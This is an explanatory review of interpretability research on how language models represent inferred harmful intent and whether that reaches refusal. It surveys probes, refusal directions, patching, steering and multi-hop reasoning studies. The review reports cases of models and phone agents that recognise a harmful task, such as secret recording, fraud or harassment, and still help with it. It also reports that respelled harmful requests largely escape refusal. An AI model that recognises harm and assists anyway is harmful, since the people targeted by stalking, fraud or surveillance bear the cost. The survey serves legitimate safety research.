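# Where a language model represents inferred harmful intent, and whether it reaches refusal

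## Stated intent, inferred intent and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these networks also train them to refuse requests for help with something harmful. A model may refuse when the user states the harmful purpose but help with the same aim when the purpose has to be inferred from the context.

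We can't tell why from the outside. The network may never have combined the facts, or it may have combined them without the result affecting its reply. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has tools that can in principle distinguish these cases. Two areas of this research are relevant: how models combine facts internally, and how they represent harm and produce refusals.

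### One question in three settings

Suppose a user sends a chatbot this message:

> My ex moved away and won't tell me where. Her sister's posts tag a bakery. Which town is it in?

(A real message would name the bakery.) Taken sentence by sentence, there is nothing here to refuse. The town a bakery is in is public knowledge. But the sister probably tagged the bakery while visiting, so the bakery's town is probably where the ex now lives, and the ex has chosen to keep that from the user. Put together, the user seems to be looking for someone who doesn't want to be found. That is an *inferred intent*: a purpose that follows only from combining pieces of the context. A *stated intent* is a purpose that the user puts into words:

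> My ex is hiding from me and I want to find her. Her sister's posts tag a bakery. Which town is it in?

A harmless control keeps the ending and changes the opening:

> My friend moved away and has invited me to visit. Her sister's posts tag a bakery. Which town is it in?

The last two sentences are identical in every version, so any difference in the network's internal state at the final question mark must come from the opening. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, built prompts the same way for a harmless contrast. Someone shares a birdhouse they made and wants either praise or criticism, and only the words before the identical final message show which.

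*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines intent as the communicative goal underlying a request. Under its strict test, a model understands intent if it gives the same distribution of responses to prompts with the same intent, and a different distribution when the intent differs. A model that refuses a request when the harmful intent is stated, but answers when the intent has to be inferred, fails this test, provided the two prompts have the same intent.

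The sender may not mean harm, and "won't tell me where" is fairly weak evidence that they do. Some people who write the bakery message are stalkers. Others may be afraid of the ex and want to know which town to avoid, have court papers to serve, or just be curious. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. How many malicious senders it takes to justify refusing depends on the stakes. The model should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million means harm, and help with others even if most do, because they can do little damage.

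A rough formula makes the trade-off plain. Let q be the share of senders who mean harm, H the harm that each of them does with the answer, and B the benefit to each of the rest. Helping does more good than ill when

q × H < (1 − q) × B

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the break-even share of harmful senders is one in a hundred. Finding a person in hiding can end in violence, and most honest senders lose little if the model declines, so the threshold for the bakery message is low. It is still above zero, and if the hint in the opening were fainter, the right reply would be to name the town.

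OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the rulebook for its own models, sets a similar rule. The model should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context. When the intent is unclear, it should typically assume the best and comply, without quizzing the user about motives. For example, it should answer "What is the volume of a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter?" with a formula, but decline the same calculation when the user says it is for working out how much explosive to buy. OpenAI still expects the model to infer some intent. If a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy rope, OpenAI counts a plain list of shops as a violation, even though the user has stated no harmful intent.

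OpenAI also bars its models from giving out private information about people, even when it is available online, and says that what counts as private depends partly on context. The model can apply this rule to the bakery message only once it connects the bakery with the woman. A helpful answer to an inferred-intent prompt counts as a failure only if the inference was strong enough, and someone has to judge that for each prompt.

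### What happens in one forward pass

The network first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a study of how to explain these methods to non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which a stack of *layers* then revises. The vector at a given layer and position is an *activation*. The *residual stream* is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, credits the residual stream idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

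A layer does its work in two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" in "Which town is it in?" can take in something from "bakery". It only looks backwards: a position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position alone, and researchers often describe it as a kind of memory that adds stored facts to the stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the whole update in two lines. With x(i) for the vector at position i on entering a layer:

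x′(i) = x(i) + Attention(x(1), …, x(i))

x(i) for the next layer = x′(i) + MLP(x′(i))

After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these probabilities to pick the next token. One run through the model, from the first layer to this final step, is a *forward pass*. To write a second token, the model appends the first to the text and runs again.

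In the two equations, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 12 reads the output of layer 11 at the current and earlier positions, and cannot use anything layer 25 computes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 32-layer model infers only at layer 25 that the user is looking for someone in hiding, but the components that recognise harmful purposes are in layers 12 to 18. Those components will already have run on a state that did not contain the inference. The next pass doesn't help by itself, because layer 12 at the new position can read only the layer-12 states of the earlier positions, which have not changed. A late result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as text, which later passes then take as input.

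*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) repeats the common view that early layers represent surface form, middle layers compose meaning and late layers resolve pragmatic matters, such as what a speaker wants. An unstated purpose is a pragmatic matter, so it could well appear only in the late layers.

This research often examines two places in the text. Chat software wraps the user's message in fixed formatting tokens. The *last instruction token* is the final token of the user's message, here the question mark. The *post-instruction tokens* are the formatting tokens that follow it, up to where the reply begins. At both places, attention can draw on the whole message, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last post-instruction token.

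### Five steps to a refusal

For the model to refuse the bakery message because of what the user seems to be doing, five things have to happen.

1. The facts are available. The message supplies some of them, such as the ex's silence. Training must have supplied others, such as the bakery's town and the habit people have of posting from places where they visit family.
2. The model combines the facts into an intent: this user is trying to find someone who is avoiding them.
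3. The model judges that intent harmful.
4. The judgment reaches the refusal features, the parts of the internal state that push the reply towards declining.
5. The model refuses.

"Judges" is shorthand for a shift in the model's activations towards the pattern they show for requests it treats as harmful. It does not imply that the model deliberates.

A break at almost any point produces the same friendly reply naming a town. The exception is a model that lacks information about the bakery. It can't help anyone find the ex, and an observer might think it is being cautious when it only lacks the information.

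The stated version of the message supplies the result of step 2. A model that refuses it must be able to carry out steps 3 to 5, at least when the intent is stated. If the same model answers the inferred version, step 2 may have failed, but so may step 3. The model may represent an inferred intent at a different layer, or in a different form, from a stated one, and step 3 may respond only to the stated one.

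### The instruments

Most of the tools below assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Moving a vector in one direction makes it more "harmful", for example, and moving it in another makes it more "French". In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much better support for a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work like this, than for a strong form in which all of them do.

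A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself alone. They run the model on many labelled prompts, record the activation h at one layer and position, and fit a vector of weights w and an offset b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for prompts with the property and near 0 for the rest. The product w·h measures how far the activation points along w, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its known weaknesses. One of them is that probes latch on to whatever separates the training examples. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained harmfulness probes on Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google. One probe got 99.6% right on prompts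 like those it had trained on and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of plainly harmful requests. A careless bakery probe could do the same by learning that "ex" is bad and "friend" is good.

The *difference-of-means direction* needs no training. Researchers average the activations over harmful prompts, average them over harmless ones, and subtract:

r = mean(h over harmful prompts) − mean(h over harmless prompts)

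Arditi and colleagues computed this difference from 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and every post-instruction token, and kept the vector that had the most effect on refusal. The result was a *refusal direction*, whose strength raises or lowers the chance that the model refuses. A *harmfulness direction*, by contrast, tracks whether the model takes the request to be harmful, whether or not it refuses. The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, including length and topic, so how well it isolates the intended property depends on how closely the sets match in other respects.

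The *logit lens* applies the final step of the forward pass, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to an intermediate layer. It computes softmax(hW), where h is the layer's vector, W is the model's output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words for each layer, which makes it the easiest of these tools to read. It suits concepts that have a one-word name, such as a town, but "wants to find someone who is hiding" has no such name. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried it on medical messages, looking for words like "emergency" and "ambulance". Even when the model flagged the danger, those words had an average rank of about 13,000 at the last layer. A word's absence from the top of the list is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

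*Activation patching* changes the computation instead of reading it. Researchers run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save an activation. Then they run it on another prompt, the recipient, with the saved activation pasted in at the same place, and measure

effect = output of the patched run − output of the unpatched run

In Lincroft and colleagues' textbook example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". If pasting one activation from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run changes the answer to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference. For the bakery messages, one would paste an activation from the stated-intent run into the inferred-intent run and measure the change in the probability of refusal. A variant, *path patching*, limits the change to what one chosen component passes to another (*MURANO*, 2026). Patching takes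 computing time because each place tested needs its own forward pass, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that the pasting can itself introduce artefacts.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction r to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αr, where α sets the strength. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. So adding the direction is enough to cause a refusal. Steering alone can't show whether the direction was missing when the model answered some other request.

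*Sparse autoencoders* deal with crowding. Networks seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

a = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc), and then ĥ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here a gives the strength of each dictionary item, σ is a simple non-linear function, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, which keeps ĥ close to h and most entries of a at zero. Each dictionary item is a *feature*, and many have a readable meaning. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the activation. Its great advantage over a probe is that nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. But training can favour broad features over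 rare, specific ones, and the imperfect copy can differ from what the model computes. A dictionary may therefore lack a concept as rare and specific as "trying to locate a person in hiding". *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) surveys newer tools that train a second language model to describe activations in sentences.

### Decodable is not the same as used

A *decodable* property is easily mistaken for one the model *uses*. A property is decodable if an outside classifier can recover it from the activations. The model uses it if changing its representation there would change what the model does.

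A sufficiently powerful classifier could find the intent of the bakery message in the raw tokens, because the text already contains everything needed to guess it. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple. If a linear probe works at layer 20 and fails at layer 2, the layers between have done some of the inference. A linear probe can also fail when the model does hold the information, because it may be stored in a nonlinear form. Bartoszcze and colleagues mention models that encode the state of a game board in this way.

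Testing whether a model uses the information a probe can read requires intervening in the model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and checked whether its word predictions got worse. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

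Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same split among individual features, though they studied truth rather than harmful intent. They broke a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse autoencoder features and compared the 100 features the probe relied on most with the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the gap.

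The most quoted kind of result compares a probe that performs well with a model that replies poorly. Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a real danger. The task resembles detecting harmful intent because the model has to recognise a hazard, though nobody intends one. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe on its activations scored 98.2% on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random dangerous message above a random benign one. The paper subtracts 45% from 98.2% and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but the two figures aren't comparable, because AUROC measures ranking while the 45% depends on how readily the model raises an alarm.

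A worse problem is that a single doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous messages, while 188 of the 256 benign ones came from real patient encounters. A probe that only distinguished that doctor's prose from the real messages would classify most of the set correctly. The probe also scored 95.4% at layer 3, much earlier than one would expect a model to represent a drug interaction. Some of what looks like unused knowledge may therefore be writing style. The same objection would apply to a bakery experiment without its harmless control.

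## How often models refuse harm they have to infer

Models refuse harm much less often when they have to infer it than when the user states it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models responded safely to nearly every stated harmful request, but to between 52% and 60% of requests when they had to infer the harmful aim. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, nearly always inferred the aim in matched harmless requests. In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) report that four more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, still produce stereotypes, hateful text and discriminatory code when the harm depends on unstated context.

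The problem also occurs when nobody is trying to get past a safeguard. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) studies how models respond to messages from people who may be in a mental health crisis. When the message was indirect or read like a request for information, models were more likely to give neutral, accurate or even instructional answers, with little or no attention to the risk. Yet the same models could label such messages as signs of a crisis. In one example, much like the case in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asked about getting a rope and the model simply explained how to get one. These users don't intend to harm anyone else, but the model still has to infer their purpose from hints.

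A model that can label a message as a crisis but then answers it as a shopping question is able to understand the message. It is harder to tell whether the model understood it while answering.

### Scoring understanding and refusal separately

A safe reply is weak evidence that a model understood the request. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that involve several images, and used a language model judge to sort the safe replies by type. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, 47% of the safe replies were irrelevant because the model had misunderstood the request, and 2% were refusals that correctly named the harm. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 6% of the safe replies were misunderstandings, and 78% were harmless generalities that avoided the request. The judge classed these generalities as cases where the model had understood, which is a guess about the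 model's internal state based on what it wrote.

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, questioned the models directly, using a test that imitates an assistant in smart glasses. Each of its 2,902 items combines a few seconds of first-person video with a harmful spoken request. The request reveals most of the speaker's purpose and the video shows who or what it refers to, so the intent is partly stated and partly inferred.

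The researchers recorded whether each model refused, counting as a refusal any reply that withheld usable help for safety reasons. They also asked each model what action the user wanted, and whether that action could plausibly cause harm, to whom and how. A model counted as understanding a request if it got the action right and scored at least three out of five on the harm question. GPT-4.1 did the grading, and at that threshold it agreed well with human graders. The table gives results for five of the nine models, as percentages of all requests.

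| Model | Understood and refused | Understood but answered | Not understood but refused | Not understood and answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 41.7 |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 53.4 |

For all seven open models in the study, the most common failure was answering a request without recognizing the harm in it. Gemini, however, usually recognized the harm in the requests it answered unsafely. For example, when asked about secretly recording someone, it correctly identified the intent, the victim and the loss of privacy, but still suggested places to hide the camera.

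Across all nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests the model understood and 24.4% for the rest. Part of that difference arises because Muse Spark both understands and refuses more requests than the other models. But every model refused more often when it understood the request, from 36% against 33% for Baichuan to 63% against 30% for Gemma. Understanding a request seems to make refusal more likely, but for most of these models it is far from sufficient for refusal.

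Requests counted as "not understood" include two kinds of failure, missing the intended action and missing its harm. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B often missed only the harm, naming the action in 75% of cases but the harm in 37%. VITA-1.5 named the action correctly in only 34%. Models did worst on requests that endangered the user, usually by calling them harmless. Gemini understood 47% of these requests, compared with 84% of those that endangered someone else in view. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as the user's own choice. If so, some of these failures reflect a different standard for what counts as harm.

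A major weakness of the method here is that a model may work out the danger only because the researchers asked. A question about whether an action could hurt anyone is a strong hint to think about harm, and the user's original request contains no such hint.

### Meaning that a model can recover but may not use

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested requests that state their harmful purpose outright, but in a spelling that the model may struggle to read. It measured understanding with a question that does not mention harm. Because the model has to recover a meaning before it can refuse, the results concern a case comparable to inferred intent, not inferred intent itself.

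Ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, received 200 harmful requests in ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English, and the same requests in an unfamiliar spelling. The respelled Arabic was in Latin letters, as people often type it online. The respelled Hindi was in ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin letters, and the respelled English had digits replacing some letters. Average refusal rates fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English.

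These models may have failed to read the requests, or they may have read them and failed to refuse. A test of reading that counted refusals would be circular, because a refusal is itself a sign that the model has read the request. Bin Safi's main test gives the model no chance to refuse. It shows the model the respelled request and four possible meanings in the ordinary script, labelled A to D, then records the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters before it writes anything.

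The wrong options were the requests closest to the right one in wording and length. Small models tend to favour particular answer letters whatever the question, so Bin Safi ran each item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Bin Safi also checked that each model could pick out an exact copy of the text it was given, and dropped the results where it could not. That left 12 combinations of model and spelling across five models, with 50 requests in each.

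In all 12 cases, the models identified the meaning of the request more often than they *engaged* with it (refused it or answered it on topic). The gap ranged from 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, picked the right meaning in 78.5% of trials with Arabic written in Latin letters but engaged with only 4% of the same requests.

Some of the gap is guesswork. A model that knows the meaning of a share k of the requests, and guesses among four options for the rest, will score

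accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

On the Arabic requests, Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 78.5% gives a k of about 71%, still far above 4%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy of 42% gives a k of about 23%, close to the 20% of requests it engaged with, so the smallest of the 12 gaps almost disappears. Most of the other gaps remain large.

Recognising a meaning in a list is also easier than working it out unaided, especially when the Arabic options sound like the Latin-letter text. Bin Safi repeated the Arabic and Hindi tests with the options in English, which rules out matching by sound, and the gap shrank to between 15 and 53.5 points. In another test, the models rewrote ITRANS requests in the Hindi script. ITRANS is a fixed scheme, so a program can compare the output with the correct text. Five of six models produced a recognisable version of more than 97% of the requests, but 50% similarity was enough to count as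 recognisable. A model can also convert letters without understanding the words.

Most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help, as they should have if the model had understood the requests and only failed to refuse them. Off-topic text made up 52% to 64% of the replies to the respelled requests, depending on the language, compared with about 1% or less for the ordinary spellings. On-topic answers never averaged above 9%. Across all 12,000 replies, in both spellings, only 1% contained specific, usable harmful content.

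A model that understood what the user wanted but failed to decline would be unlikely to write about something else. It is more likely, as Bin Safi also concludes, that the model does not recover the meaning in an ordinary run, although it can when a question calls for it. The results for individual requests fit this explanation. Models refused 18% of the requests whose meaning they had identified in the multiple-choice test and 8% of the others, so a model's ability to identify a meaning when asked is a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

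A model's answer doesn't show whether it has inferred the user's intent, because it can name the bakery's town either way.

Bin Safi then had each model rewrite the request in the ordinary script and gave it that version as a new request. The test covered five models and all three languages, with 50 requests for each of the 15 combinations. Refusals rose in 11 combinations, stayed level in one and fell in three. The largest increase was for Gemma-3-4B on the Hindi requests, where refusals rose from 34% to 86%. The model refused 100% of the same requests in ordinary Hindi.

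Models that decoded the requests better regained more of their lost refusals, with a correlation of 0.62. When Llama-3.2-3B garbled the English requests, its refusals dropped from 74% to 42%. These models can evidently judge and refuse the requests once the text is plain. But the decoded requests also resemble those in safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that recovering the meaning without writing it out would have had the same effect.

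### Recognising a harmful task and doing it anyway

Software agents that operate a phone can recognize when a task is harmful. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, collected 144 misuse tasks based on real violations of laws and regulations, including harassment, fraud and fake reviews. They gave the agents two versions of each task, with the same system prompt and screenshot. In one, the user asks the agent to carry out the task. In the other, the user asks it to judge whether the task is harmful and explain why.

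Qwen3.5-Plus, a large model from Alibaba, recognised 93.1% of the misuse tasks as harmful and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 144 benign ones. When told to carry out misuse tasks, it refused 2.2% at the first step. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model built for operating apps, recognised 68.8% and refused none. GPT-5.4-medium recognised 96.5% and refused 37.9%. The refusal rates come from 1,381 tasks that the researchers derived from the 144, so they don't cover exactly the same requests as the recognition rates. Refusal rates were about the same when the researchers tested the 144 tasks at every step.

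The first step may be too early to measure refusal, however. When GPT-5.4-medium worked through 50 of the tasks on a real phone, it refused 76% of them at some point, so much of its apparent gap between recognition and refusal was a delay. The other agents improved less. The refusal rate of ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro rose from 7.5% at the first step to 20% on the phone, and GUI-Owl never refused.

Some of the tasks come close to testing inferred intent. An insult or a threat is visible in the instruction, while a fraudulent message can look like an ordinary post until one considers its purpose. At the first step, Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks and 1.4% of the fraud tasks. This difference is consistent with agents finding hidden purposes harder to spot, but the recognition scores cover all the tasks together, so they can't show whether Gemini missed the fraud or recognised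 it and went ahead.

Sun and colleagues also examined single neurons in the feed-forward layers of two of the small agents. They applied the difference-of-means method to these neurons, using 1,500 plain questions, some harmful and some benign. They defined *safety neurons* as those whose difference was more than three standard deviations above the average for their layer. GUI-Owl had about 4,000 of them. These neurons responded strongly when the agent had to judge a misuse task, but their activity fell towards the level for benign tasks when the agent had to carry out the same task.

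The researchers take this as a sign that the agent still knows about the harm but that this knowledge is suppressed while it works. However, the comparison lacks a control. They measured the neurons while the agent judged misuse tasks and while it carried out both misuse and benign tasks, but not while it judged benign ones. The judging prompt contains the word "harmful" and asks for reasons, which alone might activate neurons selected for their response to harmful questions. If so, the activity during judging would overstate how much of the harm the agent had recognised, and the drop in activity would partly reflect the change of prompt.

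A steering test is more informative. When the researchers raised the activity of the safety neurons at the last input token, GUI-Owl's refusals of misuse tasks rose from none to 62–65%, while its success rate on benign tasks fell only from 61% to 57–60%. Because the same change affected the two sets of tasks so differently, the agent's internal state must already have distinguished them in some way. The agent may have recognized the harm, but the benign tasks came from a separate benchmark and may have differed in many other respects.

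Ordinary chat models show a similar gap, even without the task of operating a phone, which might also cause an agent to ignore a harm. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas, such as human trafficking, scientific fraud and surveillance, and gave each scenario to five open models in two forms. One form asked the model to identify the harm, and the other asked for help in committing it. The user states the purpose, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and any failure happens at a later step.

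Bugaud counted the pairs in which a model both identified the harm well and gave substantial help with it. The share was 4% for trafficking; 13% or 14% for corruption, environmental crime and election manipulation; 39% for labour abuses; 53% for scientific fraud; and 79% for surveillance. A language model scored all the replies and no human checked the scores, although a second model agreed closely with the first on which replies were helpful.

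Five commercial models helped with far fewer of the harmful requests when Bugaud tested them through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that may add its own filters. GPT-4.1 helped with 12.6% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.2%. The high figures therefore apply to a group of open models, not to the best current systems.

Because refusal varies between subjects, a fair test of inferred intent has to use harms that the model reliably refuses when they are stated. If a model helps with surveillance even when the user states the purpose, researchers can't tell from its answer to a bakery message whether it can infer that purpose.

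Bugaud lists several possible explanations for the spread and tests none of them. One is that refusal depends more on particular words, such as "bribe", than on what the user intends. That would also explain the gap for inferred intent, because users who only hint at their purpose leave those words out. A model could then infer the purpose and still not refuse.

### Why replies can't locate the failure

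Suppose a model names the bakery's town but, when asked in a separate chat what the sender wants, answers that they seem to be looking for an ex who is avoiding them. It may even add that this could be dangerous. The model evidently has the facts it needs and can combine them to identify the harm when asked.

That still leaves most of the five-step chain unresolved. The model can name a town without using the facts about the ex, so it may not have combined the facts while answering, and a failure at any later step would look the same. The refusal features may have become active, but too weakly to outweigh the tendency to answer helpfully. It's also possible that nothing failed, and the model treated the hint as too faint to justify refusing. The separate chat would go the same way in all of these cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

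Asking the model more questions won't help, because each one changes the text it is processing. A question about the sender's motives can cause the inference it was meant to detect. The evidence has to come from the run in which the model named the town, and from activations at the question mark and the formatting tokens after it, before the model writes anything.

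## How a model combines facts within one forward pass

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a language model needs two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a *hop*. Lennon, whom the prompt never names, is the *bridge* between them. A model does *latent multi-hop reasoning* when it answers immediately by combining the two facts, without first writing "John Lennon".

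Most of what researchers know about how facts combine inside a forward pass comes from trivia questions like this one, and none of it concerns harmful intent. But like a bridge, an inferred intent is an intermediate result that the model does not write out, and it can affect the reply only if later layers use it.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both hops. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Ono together, so a model could link the song to her without going through Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) rules out such shortcuts by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Other researchers filter their questions differently or use invented facts.

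### From "Imagine" to Lennon to Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the two hops through six open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and filtered them by deleting part of each one. For example, if a model still answers "Yoko Ono" when "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is shortened to "The spouse of Imagine is", it may not need the performer, so they dropped the question for that model. They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

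They examined two positions: the last token of "Imagine", where the description of the bridge ends, and "is", where the model predicts the answer.

They looked for Lennon with *Patchscopes*, a form of activation patching that gets a model to put an activation into words. They saved the vector at "Imagine" from one layer and pasted it in place of the last name in a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions such as "Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". The model then wrote the last description. If it wrote about John Lennon, the vector encoded him. This worked for 46% to 75% of the questions that the models answered correctly, almost always with vectors from the early layers.

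To test whether the result moved to the final position, they used *attention knockout*, which blocks one position from receiving information from another in chosen layers. They blocked this path from "Imagine" to the final position in seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. This test and two searches for Lennon at the final position together detected information moving there in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. They then used Patchscopes and found Ono at the final position in 71% to 86% of these questions.

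The table shows the average layer at which Biran and colleagues first detected each step in two of the models. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers and LLaMA 3 70B has 80.

| Step | 8B, right answers | 8B, wrong answers | 70B, right answers | 70B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (Lennon) appears at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Information moves to the final position | 10.2 | 7.5 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
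| Answer (Ono) appears at the final position | 13.5 | 17.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |

The steps come in the expected order when the models answer correctly. When they answer wrongly, information leaves "Imagine" before Lennon has appeared there, so the final position may be getting an unfinished result.

The other models fit this explanation less well. In two of them, the bridge appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers than for right ones. The knockout test also had a looser criterion for wrong answers. Because the model had not answered correctly, the test counted any change in the output, and that alone could make the information seem to move earlier.

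The results for correct answers are also puzzling, because in three of the six models, Ono shows up at the final position at an earlier average layer than Lennon does. This may be because the averages cover different sets of questions, but it's also possible that the information that moves is not "John Lennon" in any form that Patchscopes can read.

### When the second hop starts too late

A layer can't use what later layers compute, so a model has to identify Lennon before it reaches the layers that can supply his spouse. Biran and colleagues proposed in June 2024 that models often fail at the second hop because they identify the bridge too late, and tested the idea with *back-patching*. They saved the vector at one position from a late layer, ran the same prompt again, and pasted the vector in at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, if the model identifies Lennon only at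 layer 20, pasting that layer's vector in at layer 5 makes Lennon available to the layers that can supply his spouse. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

These rates are for the best case. A question counted as rescued if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the rescues may be luck. Nobody could know beforehand which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical fix. At the final position, the best results came from moving upper-layer vectors to lower layers, which fits the theory. Back-patching shows most clearly that the models often had everything they needed to answer. It is weaker evidence that lateness caused the errors, because extra processing might help for other reasons.

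Researchers already had signs that the second hop was the weaker one. In February 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues measured how often each hop occurs in three LLaMA-2 models (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*). One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They used the logit lens to score how strongly the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to "Stevie", and checked whether the score fell when they replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller". At the best layer, the right song scored higher 71% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 70-billion one, compared with 50% by chance.

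For the second hop, they nudged the vector x in the direction that most increases this recall score R:

x̂ = x + α∇R(x)

Here α sets the size of the nudge. If the model uses the bridge, strengthening its representation of "Stevie Wonder" should bring its answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened 64% of the time in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again at the best layer. Both hops worked for about 40% of prompts, against 25% by chance. Larger models were better at producing the bridge but no better at using it.

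The results vary a lot between subjects, which the averages don't show. For example, the evidence for both hops was strong in all three models for questions about the president of a country identified by its anthem.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts always appeared in separate training examples. The models learned both and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city of birth of Russ's spouse directly. The paper points out that accuracy should be around 50% if the order of the layers were the only obstacle, because about half of all pairs of facts would happen to be stored in the right order.

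Balesni and colleagues then stored the facts in the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 only and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. The model still failed to combine them. It also failed when they rewarded it for representing the bridge at layer 10, because what it learned did not carry over to new bridges.

One suspected reason a model can fail to combine two facts is a mismatch between its internal states. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to build a state that makes it write "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to start from a state produced by reading "Hay". Nothing in this training forces the two states to be alike, so the output of the first lookup may be useless as the input to the second.

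### Layers that pass on a result without reasoning from it

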